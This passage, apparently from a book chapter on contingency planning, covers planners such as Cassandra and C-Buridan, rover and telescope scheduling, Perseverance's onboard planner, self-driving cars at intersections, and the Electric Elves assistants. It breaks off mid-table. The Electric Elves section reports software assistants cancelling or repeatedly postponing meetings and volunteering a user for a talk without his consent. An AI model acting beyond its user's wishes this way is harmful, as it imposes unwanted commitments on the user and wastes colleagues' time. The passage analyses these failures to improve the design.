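By the mid-1990s, programs could construct a contingency plan from a description of the goal and the available actions. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) illustrates one such program, Cassandra, with a driver who wants to get to Evanston, north of Chicago. She can take Western Avenue, or Ashland Avenue if Western is blocked.

Cassandra works backwards from the goal and at first ignores uncertainty. To reach Evanston, the driver takes Western, which must be open. Because the plan now depends on something unknown, Cassandra makes a second copy of the goal, labelled for the case in which Western is blocked, and plans for it separately. In this second plan it excludes every step that relies on Western being open, which produces the Ashland branch.

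Cassandra then adds a *decision step* with a rule for each branch. The driver follows the first branch if Western is open and the second if it is blocked. She can't apply these rules without knowing the state of the road, so Cassandra treats finding out as a goal and plans for it like any other. It sends her to the junction of Western and Belmont to check the traffic, where she can either stay on Western or take Belmont across to Ashland. Because looking and deciding are separate steps, she can use one observation for several decisions.

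Cassandra's weakness is that it prepares for every outcome that affects the goal. If a package is in one of two places and one of two cars will be available, the plan may need four branches. Ten such two-way uncertainties could require 1,024 branches. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that Cassandra doesn't use probabilities and can't judge whether an outcome is worth planning for. It would build the same Ashland branch whether Western was blocked every other day or once in ten years. They also found their implementation too slow for practical use.

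C-Buridan, the program by Draper and colleagues that planned for the factory robot, does use probabilities, and it allows for observations that are sometimes wrong. Its user specifies a goal and a minimum probability of success, which was 0.8 for the robot. C-Buridan then alternates between calculating the plan's chance of success and trying to improve it.

Its first plan for the robot is to paint the part, ship it and notify the supervisor. This succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, since 70% of parts are sound and painting works 95% of the time. To improve the plan, C-Buridan adds a step for rejecting flawed parts. But the robot can ship or reject only a part it hasn't yet processed, so doing either step rules out the other. C-Buridan therefore inserts an inspection before both, and makes shipping depend on the report "ok" and rejecting on the report "bad". After C-Buridan also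 moves the inspection ahead of the painting, the plan succeeds with probability 0.92. This exceeds the required 0.8, so the program stops.

If the user had asked for only a 0.6 probability of success, C-Buridan would have stopped at the first plan, which has no inspection, even though inspecting raises the chance of success by about 26 percentage points. It checks whether a plan is good enough but doesn't measure how much a branch is worth. It also recognizes only success and failure, whereas a rover that misses its best observation may still make a lesser one. Like Cassandra, it treats actions as instantaneous and their outcomes as a short list. Such a list works for a part that is either flawed or sound, but not for a drive that might take anywhere from twenty minutes to an hour.

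### A safe plan, an ambitious plan and a late decision

Bresina and colleagues used a small example to show what a rover's planner would have to weigh. In the primary plan, the rover approaches a target, digs into the soil, backs up and takes spectral images of the area, which are worth 100. After backing up, the rover can instead take a high-resolution photograph of the target, which is worth only 10 but takes about five seconds and uses almost no energy. Or the rover can abandon the target, take a low-resolution panorama worth 5, search the panorama for rocks and take spectral images of those. Completing that whole sequence is worth 55.

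A cautious planner might assume that the drive will be much slower than average. If the rover is due to start at 13:45, that assumption leads to a safe plan, which replaces the spectral images with the photograph and always earns 10 points. The ambitious primary plan earns 100 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It averages 32 points, so it succeeds about one time in three. The safe plan therefore earns 22 fewer points on average.

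The two plans are identical until the rover has backed up, so it doesn't have to choose between them before it sets off. If it could tell at that point whether it had enough time and energy left for the spectral images, it would take them 32% of the time and the photograph otherwise, for an average reward of 0.32 × 100 + 0.68 × 10 = 38.8. This is an upper limit, because the rover can measure how much time is left but can't predict exactly how long the images will take. Still, branching this late keeps most of the ambitious plan's reward and loses little when the earlier steps run slowly.

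But examining the rocks takes a long time, and if the rover waits until it has approached its target, it rarely has enough time left. Bresina and colleagues calculated the value of every single-branch plan for a rover that starts with 11 ampere-hours of energy, and found that the best branch point depends on the starting time.

| Starting time | Best plan with one branch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13:40 | Begin the primary plan and decide late | The rover can then judge better whether the spectral images will fit |
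| 13:40 to 13:48 | Go straight to the panorama and rocks, for 55 | The rock sequence still fits, and the primary plan probably doesn't |
| After 13:48 | Begin the primary plan and decide late, with the photograph as the fallback | An early step may go unusually fast, and the photograph takes only seconds |
| With very little time left | Take the panorama at once, for 5 | The rover probably won't even get as far as the photograph |

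With that much energy, a rover starting at 13:45 should go straight to the rocks instead of following the safe plan or the ambitious one. The rocks are worth more than the 38.8 it could expect by deciding late. A late branch point is often better because the rover learns as it goes, but the rover should branch early when its best alternative is about to become impossible.

The table also shows why *branch conditions*, the rules for when to take a branch, are awkward to write. The rover should start with the panorama if it sets off between 13:40 and 13:48, or if it sets off very late, but not in between. When energy varies as well, the condition becomes an irregular region on a graph of time against energy. Small errors in the region's boundary usually do little harm, because the two branches are worth about the same there. They matter more where a branch's value drops suddenly. The rock sequence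 takes a fairly predictable time, so its value falls from 55 to 5 as soon as the rover sets off too late to finish it.

Bresina and colleagues divided time and energy into small steps and worked backwards from the rewards to find the exact answer. Even this toy problem had about 2.7 million states, and the count grows exponentially with the number of actions. The method also fails if the battery can recharge during the day, as a solar-powered rover's does.

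### Branching where the plan is likeliest to fail

A simpler approach already existed for telescopes. *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (Drummond, Bresina and Swanson, 1994) describes an automatic telescope that works through a list of observations overnight, unattended. Each observation has to start within a certain time window. Before each one, the telescope searches for its star, which takes longer if the sky is hazy or the telescope is pointing slightly off. These delays add up, and if they make an observation miss its window, the schedule breaks and the telescope stops to compute a new one.

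Just-In-Case scheduling uses the hour before twilight to prepare for the points where a schedule is most likely to break. It starts with an ordinary schedule and estimates when each observation might finish. Suppose the first starts at minute 9 and takes 8 to 12 minutes, so it finishes between minutes 17 and 21. The second takes 8 to 16 minutes, so it finishes between minutes 25 and 37. The program treats all the finishing times as equally likely, so if the third has to start by minute 34, the chance of a break there is 3/12, or 25%. For later observations, it multiplies the chance of missing the window by the chance that the schedule gets that far. It then finds the most likely break, has the ordinary scheduler build a new schedule from that point, attaches it as a branch, and repeats.

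Drummond and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, using observation times recorded at a real telescope in Arizona. The original schedule of 116 observations had a 40% chance of breaking 14% of the way into the night and a 40% chance of running to the end. With ten branches added, the telescope got through 96% of the night on average before it needed a new schedule. Each branch took about a minute to add, so an hour would be enough for about fifty.

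The results are impressive for such a simple method, but the telescope suited it well. A few likely breaks accounted for most of the risk, and the replacement schedules were no more likely to break than the original. The durations were also fairly predictable, typically varying by about 2.5% of their average, and Drummond and colleagues say they would have been less fortunate with more uncertainty. Also, a telescope that misses one star still has the rest of the night for others, whereas a rover that fails late in its plan may have an empty battery.

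### Branching where it adds the most

Dearden and colleagues use a plan of two actions to illustrate the problem. The rover has 20 units of energy, each action uses between 5 and 15, and completing both earns a reward of 100. The first action can't exhaust the battery, so the plan is most likely to fail during the second. Just-In-Case scheduling would put its branch there, but that branch is worthless because if the second action fails, there is no energy left for an alternative.

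A numerical example shows where the branch should go. Suppose each action is equally likely to use any amount of energy between 5 and 15 units. The plan then succeeds half the time, for an average of 50. Suppose the rover also has a fallback that needs 5 units and earns 30 instead of 100. Choosing the fallback at the start would be a mistake, since 30 is less than 50. After the first action, however, the rover knows how much energy is left. With r units left, the second action succeeds with probability (r − 5)/10, so carrying on is worth 10 × (r − 5) on average. This is less than 30 when r is below 8. A rover that takes the fallback in those cases and otherwise carries on averages 54.5.

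So the same fallback adds nothing at the start, 4.5 in the middle and nothing at the end. The gain also depends on the branch condition. If the operators told the rover to give up whenever failure was more likely than success, it would take the fallback whenever it had fewer than 10 units left. The branch would then add only 2.5, because the rover would sometimes give up when it should continue. With 9 units left, for example, a 40% chance of 100 is still better than a certain 30.

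The general formula, from Dearden and colleagues, is

gain = ∫ P(r) × max(0, B(r) − M(r)) dr

Here P(r) is the probability of having r units left at the branch point, M(r) is the value of carrying on with the main plan, and B(r) is the value of the best branch. The max means the rover takes the branch only when it is worth more than the main plan. The branch condition is set where B and M are equal, which in the example is at 8 units.

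Their method, incremental contingency planning, begins with a *seed plan* based on the average time and energy each action takes. The planner simulates this plan many times to find P and M at every possible branch point. It then calculates the gain at each point, adds a branch where the gain is highest, and repeats the process with the enlarged plan.

B, the value of the best branch, is hard to compute exactly because the planner would have to build that branch at every point it considers. Dearden and colleagues instead estimate B by working backwards from the goals. Suppose a goal worth 5 requires two actions, each of which uses 10 units but can start only if at least 15 are available. The rover needs 15 units before the second action, and therefore 25 before the first. A lesser goal, worth 1, takes three actions that need 6 units in total if the rover does them in the right order. So the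 best branch from the start is worth nothing below 6 units, 1 between 6 and 25, and 5 from 25 upwards. The planner makes these tables once for the whole problem, and can then look up an estimate for any branch point without planning the branch.

The estimate assumes that every action in the branch will use exactly its average amount of energy, although uncertainty about those amounts is the reason for having branches. It also ignores how one action can interfere with another. The planner adds one branch at a time and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss a better combination. For small problems, *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) gives an algorithm that finds the best plan with a limited number of branches.

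The method has two further gaps. It assumes that gathering information uses no resources and always gives the correct answer, which is reasonable for reading a clock or a battery gauge but not for taking a close look at a rock. It also can't add a preparatory step before the branch point, such as warming up a backup system, even though such preparation is one of the reasons to plan ahead. Dearden and colleagues listed both as future work. They were still building the system when they published and reported no test of it, so the argument for placing branches by expected gain rests on sound logic rather than a record like the telescope's.

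### What Perseverance decides for itself

JPL now lets the Perseverance rover do more of its own scheduling. Operators used to set the order of activities and give each a fixed time, with a margin in case earlier ones ran late, so the rover sat idle whenever it finished early. Since October 2023, Perseverance has used a system called Simple Planner. According to a comparison by JPL, operators now supply criteria from which the rover works out the order and timing itself. The rover also decides when to sleep, wake and heat its instruments.

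People on Earth still choose the activities and the windows in which each may happen. The mission's scientists were told that the planner can adjust the times only within those windows, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025). People on Earth usually lay out the route as well, by choosing waypoints at which the rover takes up new instructions. For a demonstration in December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's Claude models generate the waypoints from the images and data that human planners use, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The demonstration did not change how much the rover decides for itself.

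JPL gave the rover more control over its schedule in stages. At first the rover could start activities early or late, but always in the same order. Later it could also change the order within limits its operators set, extend its drives and add optional activities.

A rover's computer can therefore now replan onboard, provided that the problem is small enough. The planner runs when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes at an unexpected time, and at regular intervals in between. To save computing time, it places activities one after another and never moves one it has already placed. Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days and had run 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Plans still need approval, but JPL approves the activities and their limits instead of an exact timetable. This makes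 checking harder. Chien notes that frequent rescheduling creates many branch points, and the team could test only some of the possible outcomes.

The optional activities are the closest thing in this system to a prepared branch. For example, scientists might ask the rover to film dust devils only if it has time and energy to spare. Pollock argued that most contingencies in decision-theoretic plans have this form, with a condition for taking one course of action and no alternative if the condition isn't met. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its planned work.

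That success rate suggests that the forecasts made on Earth are too pessimistic. If an extra activity fits 96% of the time, the operators could probably have included it in the main plan. Waldram describes the same bias in the operators' models, which predict that the battery will run lower than it does. This makes the energy the rover saves hard to use. When the battery is almost full, the planner keeps the rover's computer awake to avoid overcharging. More optional activities or better forecasts would put some of that energy to use.

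## A self-driving car at an intersection: delaying commitment

Perseverance's operators plan a day ahead, whereas a self-driving car can replan several times a second. But the car may have only a few seconds before it is too late to stop. Suppose the car plans to drive straight through an intersection. An oncoming driver will either yield or turn left across its path, and the car doesn't yet have enough information to predict which.

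There is a 20% chance that the other driver turns instead of yielding. Going straight carries no penalty if he yields and a penalty of 100 if he turns, because the cars collide. Stopping carries a penalty of 10 for delay and discomfort, whatever he does. Slowing down carries a penalty of 2 and lets the car see what he does before it either drives on or stops for a further penalty of 10.

| What the car does | Other driver yields (80%) | Other driver turns (20%) | Expected cost |
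|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight on | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Stops | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slows, then chooses | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Slowing is a hedge, and its expected loss is less than half that of stopping. If p is the probability of a turn, the expected loss is 100p for going, 10 for stopping and 2 + 10p for slowing, so slowing is best whenever p is between about 2% and 80%. A real collision is far worse than ten needless stops. Assigning it a larger loss would push the lower limit towards zero but leave the upper limit at 80%, because that limit depends only on the losses from slowing and stopping.

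If the car knew from the start what the other driver would do, its average cost would be 2. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to stop, at a cost of 10. The information is therefore worth 8, and the car can get it by slowing, at a cost of 2.

### One first move, several continuations

A real car has to choose its steering and acceleration from moment to moment. One common method is *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a program plans the next few seconds, carries out only the first command, then plans again using new observations. Ordinary MPC plans for a single predicted future. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, added a second, parallel plan that avoids a specific emergency. They tested it on an automated research vehicle making a left turn that might be icy. Their controller left the prescribed path to approach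 the turn more conservatively than an ordinary MPC controller did, which greatly reduced the consequences when there was ice.

At the intersection, a contingency MPC program plans one trajectory for the case in which the other driver yields and another for the case in which he turns. It requires both to begin with the same commands. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, give a general form of the problem, which for a single branch point reduces to

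minimize Σᵢ wᵢ × Cᵢ(uᵢ)

subject to uᵢ(t) = uⱼ(t) for all branches i and j, at every time t before t_b

Here uᵢ is the series of commands in branch i, Cᵢ is the penalty for that branch's delay, discomfort and so on, and wᵢ is the branch's weight, usually the probability of the outcome it prepares for. The *branching time*, t_b, is when the car should be able to tell the outcomes apart. The second line is the identical-controls constraint, which engineers call *non-anticipativity* because it stops the plan from using information the car doesn't have yet.

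Without this constraint, the program would drive straight on in the branch where the other driver yields and brake at once in the branch where he turns. The average cost would be 2, but no car could carry out the plan, because it would have to know which branch it was in. If the constraint held for the whole plan, the car would have to use one set of commands for both outcomes, and it would stop, at a cost of 10. Slowing has a cost of 4, which is between the two.

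The formulation also requires every branch to be safe, however unlikely it is. The probabilities affect only how far the shared commands favour one outcome over another. Even if the chance of a turn is 1%, the car must still be able to stop, whereas under the simple calculation it would go.

The car carries out only the first shared command. It then observes the other driver again, updates the probabilities and re-solves the whole problem, so it usually discards a branch long before reaching it. The branches are there to keep the next command from ruling out a response the car may need.

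### Reacting and assuming the worst

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of planning *proactive*. A *reactive* system follows its normal plan until it detects a problem, then switches to a fallback such as emergency braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from the point where the paths cross, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so if it keeps its speed, it must begin braking within two seconds. A reactive car will stop in time if it detects the turn after 1.5 seconds, but not after three. A proactive car can extend the deadline by slowing gently to 5 metres per second over the first two seconds. It will then need only 2.5 metres to stop, so it can wait until 4.5 seconds to decide whether to do so.

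Reactive systems are still useful when a tyre bursts or a sensor fails, because the car must regain control immediately and a fallback worked out in advance needs little computing at that moment. The review finds that designers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively and increasingly handle other road users proactively. It recommends combining the two, with each branch of the plan ending in a state from which the fallback is known to work. If the car relies on the fallback alone, a sudden switch to it can be uncomfortable for passengers (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*).

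Worst-case planning chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst values in the table are 100 for going, 12 for slowing and 10 for stopping, so the car stops. It would stop even if the chance of a turn were one in a million, because this rule doesn't use probabilities. In busy traffic, a car that plans this way may hardly move, which roboticists call the *frozen robot problem*.

### How long to wait for an answer

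The program has to estimate the branching time before it knows when the other driver's intention will show. Suppose that it will show after four seconds. The same car, 30 metres from the crossing point, will behave quite differently depending on what its program assumes:

- If the program commits at once to the likelier outcome, the car drives on at full speed. After two seconds it can no longer stop, and one time in five the other driver turns.
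- If the program always assumes that the answer will come at the next step, it keeps the option of stopping but has little reason to slow early. After two seconds the car brakes as hard as it can, and it comes to rest at the crossing point just as the other driver yields.
- If the program correctly assumes four seconds, the car brakes half as hard. When the other driver yields, it is still rolling at 5 metres per second and has kept enough room to stop.
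- If the program assumes that no answer will come within the period it plans for, it needs one trajectory that is safe in both cases, so it plans to stop.

If the program expects an answer too early, the car can therefore collide or stop needlessly. The collision happens if the program acts at the branching time as though the answer had arrived. If it checks what information it has and keeps its fallback, the error usually causes only delay and discomfort.

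Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared these four assumptions by simulating a pedestrian who might walk to either side of the road and a car that might change lanes while being overtaken. They ran each scenario from 70 starting positions and varied how predictably the people moved. Planners that considered both possibilities failed in fewer than 1% of runs, while those that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. Driving was also more efficient when the planner estimated the branching time than when it assumed the answer would come at the next step or never. A version given the true branching time did better still.

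They estimate the branching time by imagining, for each possible intention, that the other person acts on it exactly as predicted. The program calculates how its belief would change with each observation and when it would become nearly certain, which with two possibilities means about 96% sure. It then takes the latest of these times. At the intersection, suppose the car observes the other driver every 0.2 seconds and each observation is twice as likely under his true intention as under the other. Starting from an 80% belief that he will yield, the car needs three observations to become nearly certain if he does yield, but seven if he is going to turn. The branching time is 1.4 seconds because the plan has to allow for the intention that takes longer to recognize.

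This estimate concerns when the car will know, but the car also has a deadline for choosing. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, calculate which positions and speeds the car can still reach, and use these to determine how long it can delay its decision and still respond safely to every predicted outcome. If the car won't know by then, it has to choose a more cautious route now.

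Replanning makes errors in the estimated branching time less serious. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner that uses a branching time of 2.4 seconds and argues that the figure doesn't have to be exact, because the car keeps updating its beliefs as it drives. If the uncertainty remains, the next plan branches later. This works only while the car can still respond to either outcome.

### When the other driver responds

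The other driver is watching the car too, and if it slows down he may take that as an invitation to turn. The calculation so far has assumed that the chance of a turn doesn't depend on what the car does. Suppose instead that slowing raises it from 20% to 50%. The expected cost of slowing is then 7 instead of 4. Slowing is still better than stopping, but a program that ignored the driver's response would underestimate its cost.

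Peters and colleagues allow for such responses by treating the encounter as a *contingency game*. The program models one version of the other driver for each intention he might have. Each version chooses the trajectory that best serves his aims, given what the car does in that case. The car chooses the plan with the lowest average cost against all the versions, and its commands must still be the same in every branch until the branching time. In a solution, called an equilibrium, neither the car nor any version of the driver could do better by changing only their own trajectory.

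To make the game solvable in practice, they assume that the car's belief stays fixed until the branching time and then becomes certain. The program can therefore work out how its movements will affect what the other driver does, but within a single plan it gains nothing from getting him to reveal his intention sooner. Zheng and colleagues describe *active* planners that can also account for the benefit of learning sooner, and so might choose a manoeuvre partly for what it will reveal, as the traveller did when she went up the hill to look at the bridge.

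Suppose the other driver is hesitating, and slowing down gives the car time to see his intention in only half of cases. In the other half, the car has to stop, for a total cost of 12. The average cost of slowing is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. The car could also slow and then edge forward where he can see it, which costs 3 instead of 2. If this makes him show his intention in time in 90% of cases, the average cost falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 13 = 5.8. Edging forward adds 1 to the initial cost but reduces the average total by 2.2, even though the chance of a turn is still 20%.

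Edging forward may also make him less willing to turn. If it lowers the chance of a turn to 10%, the average cost falls further, to 4.9. This further reduction comes from influencing the driver and is less dependable than the reduction from information. A driver who was going to yield anyway may brake sharply, and one who doesn't respond as predicted may turn into a car that is now closer to him. Zheng and colleagues warn that game-based planners are highly sensitive to errors in their assumptions about what other drivers want.

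### Two experiments from 2026

Most contingency planners assume that all uncertainty ends at the same moment. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, allowed it to end in stages. In their main simulation, a robot had to get past two people, one behind the other, each of whom might go either way, which gives four combinations. The robot's commands are the same for all four until the first person's intention is clear. The plan then splits in two, and each half splits again once the second person's intention is clear.

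In 100 pairs of simulated runs with identical starting conditions, this planner got the robot past both people safely and in time in 94% of runs, compared with 66% for a planner with a single branching time. In the 62 runs that both completed, the new planner reduced the cost of the journey by 15% and varied its commands 26% less. The older planner therefore succeeded in four runs where the new one failed. In some failures the robot became too cautious and stopped, while in others the calculation didn't reach a solution in time and the robot came too close to someone.

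The simulated people chose their movements by solving the same kind of game that the robot used to predict them, as in the experiments of Peters and colleagues. Real pedestrians and drivers won't match the robot's model so closely. The result is good evidence for using several branching times when the model is roughly right, but it doesn't show how well the planner would work around people who behave differently.

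Manas and Paschke (2026) instead removed the branches in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*. Their planner looks for a single three-second trajectory that keeps a minimum distance from every predicted position of every other vehicle. They ran it 50 times in each of six simulated highway and intersection scenarios. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its goal at a reasonable speed, without a collision, a rule violation or a planning failure. They compared their planner with two that use branches and one that considers only the most likely outcome.

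| Planner | Success | Collisions | Abandoned runs | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, safe for every predicted outcome | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 111 ms |
| Branches, weighing risk | 45.0% | 2.7% | 44.3% | 410 ms |
| Branches, using game theory | 49.0% | 0% | 49.7% | 319 ms |
| Likeliest outcome only | 39.3% | 15.3% | 34.3% | 123 ms |

At an intersection where the other vehicles had several predicted behaviours, the planner that prepared only for the most likely outcome broke a rule in 48% of runs and never succeeded. This result supports preparing for more than one future.

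The branching planners did badly mainly because they ran out of time. Most of their abandoned runs ended when a single calculation exceeded the 600-millisecond limit. At the intersection just described, the risk-weighing planner succeeded in 94% of runs, while the game-theoretic one abandoned all of them. The scoring also gave little weight to the main advantage of branching, avoiding unnecessary caution. Caution didn't lower the success rate as long as the car reached its goal within eight seconds at half its target speed or more. The experiment shows that a simple plan finished in time beats a branching plan that arrives late, but it doesn't rule out that branching helps when the computer is fast enough.

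Manas and Paschke also tested a version that penalized closeness to other cars instead of forbidding it. In a difficult left turn, this version collided in 18% of runs, while the full planner had no collisions. This is a strong reason to require safety in every branch rather than rely on penalty weights.

### Outcomes nobody listed

A contingency plan covers only the outcomes included in its program. The oncoming car might start to turn and then stall, or a cyclist might appear from behind it. The plan has no branch for either, so the car has to replan or use its reactive fallback.

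A learned model can generate a wider list of possible futures. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates a short opening segment for all the vehicles at once, then several ways the scene might continue. It scores each possible plan by its average over those continuations, weighted equally. In simulation, the researchers report better safety and comfort than existing planners. But such a model can still miss an outcome by chance. If a turn has a probability of 20% and the model draws five independent futures, about one time in three none of them will include the turn.

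Yang and colleagues' program records how sharply each nearby driver has accelerated, braked and swerved, then works out every position the driver could reach within those limits instead of predicting particular manoeuvres. The car plans an efficient trajectory together with a backup that stays clear of all those positions. If a driver does something more extreme, the program widens the limits. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulations and real-world experiments. The program doesn't account for a driver's first extreme manoeuvre unless its starting limits are wide enough to include it, and starting with such wide limits brings back some of the caution of worst-case planning.

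For scenes unlike anything in a car's training data, Zheng and colleagues describe a system by Sinha and others that uses a language model. A fast test detects that something is unusual, and a slower model then works out how to respond. In the meantime, a branching planner keeps several fallback manoeuvres available, so the car is postponing its decision until its own software has finished reasoning. (A robotaxi may also ask a remote human operator for help.)

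### Bad probabilities and slow computers

In the intersection example, the car can tolerate some error in its probability estimates. If the true chance of a turn is 20%, the car will choose correctly with any estimate between about 2% and 80%. An estimate of 1% will make it drive straight on, raising its true expected cost from 4 to 20, and an estimate of 90% will make it stop, raising the cost to 10. Overconfidence does more harm than vagueness, especially when the car is too sure that the other driver will yield.

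The same problem arises when a program has to decide whether to treat an intention as settled. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustrative threshold. At the intersection, if the car is 95% sure the other driver will yield, driving on has an expected cost of 5, compared with 2.5 for slowing. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, and it is useful only if the predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

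Computing time limits all these methods, because each extra vehicle with two possible intentions doubles the number of combinations, just as each two-way uncertainty could double the branches in Cassandra's plans. For the games that Peters and colleagues solve, computing time generally grows with the cube of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large takes about eight times as long. Lechardoy and colleagues cut the average planning time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds by working on the combinations in parallel, but this was still longer than the 0.2-second steps of their simulation. With four uncertain vehicles, a plan typically took over two seconds. Manas and Paschke's simpler planner averaged 111 milliseconds, slightly longer than its 100-millisecond steps, and sometimes took much longer.

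A program can save time by dropping the least likely outcomes, but those may be the ones that cause a crash. Bouzidi and colleagues instead merge outcomes that leave the car almost the same space to drive in. The merged branch allows only positions that are safe under all of them, so the car loses a little freedom but still prepares for every predicted outcome. Zheng and colleagues point to recent planners that run in tens of milliseconds, including on real vehicles, if the number of branches stays small.

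## Office assistants that rescheduled meetings: when to hand a decision to a person

Unlike a self-driving car, which has no time to ask its passenger what an oncoming driver will do, an office assistant can ask the person it works for, and she usually knows the answer. But she may take an hour to reply, and her colleagues may already be waiting in a meeting room, unsure whether she is coming.

From June to December 2000, about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used a team of software assistants called Electric Elves. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who built and used the system, describe it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each user had an assistant named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday postponed meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, and volunteered its user to give talks. It could track her location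 by GPS and contact her through her workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. But it could not tell from her location what she intended to do, so it often had to choose between guessing and interrupting her.

### The first design and its time limit

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what she wanted done and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard learning program used the answers to build two *decision trees*, each a series of questions about the situation that leads to a conclusion. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action or leave the decision to the user.

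Early tests went well, but the researchers soon noticed that when Friday left a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues heard nothing, so they went to the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday did what the first tree recommended. This helped, but four failures followed once the assistants began running around the clock.

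One of the Friday assistants cancelled Tambe's meeting with his division director because it had generalized too far from its examples. Its decision trees captured what users had usually wanted in similar situations, but not how serious a mistake would be. Cancelling on a director is much worse than cancelling on an office mate, and that alone was a reason to ask Tambe first.

Pynadath's assistant, Friday, cancelled his whole group's weekly research meeting when he hadn't replied within five minutes. His silence gave it no new information about his plans, so the time limit returned the decision to the assistant even though he was better able to make it. Postponing the meeting would have done much less harm.

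Another Friday assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total delay of about four hours. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was reasonable by itself, but the design didn't account for how much the repeated delays would bother the other participants.

In the fourth case, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he was unwilling to give. It had again generalized from too few examples and acted when the time ran out. Users took about two days on average to decide whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely to come at any moment, fewer than one in 500 would arrive within a five-minute limit. The same limit would be long enough for 63% of replies from users at their workstations, who took five minutes on average, and 8% from users on handheld computers, who took an hour.

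In all four cases, Friday chose only once who would decide, and at most switched control back after a fixed time. Scerri and colleagues call this a one-shot transfer of control. They concede that the decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these situations, but only from a very large number of examples.

### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* had already given a simpler rule for deciding when to ask. It describes LookOut, a prototype assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opens a message, LookOut uses a text classifier to estimate the probability that she wants to schedule something. The classifier was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut can then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she would like that, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule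 is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, and suppose that the three options have these utilities:

| What the assistant does | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these figures, the assistant should do nothing if p is below 22%, act if it is above 89%, and ask in between. The program only has to compare its estimate of p with those two thresholds, which change with the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on other work and this lowers the utility of asking by 0.2, the range for asking shrinks to between 44% and 67%. If the utility of asking falls by more than 0.3, the assistant should never ask.

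LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or just choose the two thresholds. If the program couldn't work out the day and time of a proposed meeting, it hedged by opening the calendar at the most relevant week and letting the user do the rest.

Horvitz's equations contain no term for a question that goes unanswered. Scerri and colleagues criticize LookOut for ignoring that possibility, which is true of the equations but not entirely true of the program. If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was good enough because she could open the calendar herself with a few clicks. If Friday had given up in the same way, the people at the meeting would still have been waiting.

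### Planning to hand over a decision and take it back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. It serves as a contingency plan in case the person doesn't answer. In their notation, A means the assistant decides by itself, H means it asks the human user, and D means it changes what the team has arranged, such as by postponing the meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit, so H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide".

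To compare strategies, the assistant needs four quantities:

- the *decision quality*, Q(t), which is the expected utility of a decision made at time t by whoever then has control;
- the chance of a reply over time, P(t);
- the cost of having left the matter undecided until time t, W(t);
- the effect and price of a postponement, meaning how much time it buys and what it costs the team.

The expected utility of a strategy is the value of a decision at each moment, less the cost of having waited for it, weighted by the probability that it comes at that moment:

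EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

If the assistant asks and takes the decision back at time T, the formula has two parts, one for replies that come in time and one for silence:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

A postponement turns back the clock on the waiting cost. If the assistant postpones the meeting by v minutes at time s, for a price c, the total cost by a later time t is

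W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + c

This is the sum of the loss already incurred, the smaller loss from waiting when the meeting is further away, and the loss from postponing it.

This example uses five-minute steps to avoid integrals. A researcher is due at a meeting at three o'clock. At five to three, her assistant doesn't know whether she will be there, and the others need a yes or a no. A correct answer scores 20 points and a wrong one −20. She always knows, so her answer is worth 20. The assistant guesses correctly 70% of the time, so its answer is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8. She has an even chance of replying in each five-minute period, with the reply arriving at the end. Waiting loses no points until three o'clock. After that, it loses 8 points in the first five minutes, 16 in the next five, then 24, and so on, as the people in the room lose patience. The assistant can postpone the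 meeting by ten minutes, which loses 5 points.

| Strategy | Notation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | A | 8 |
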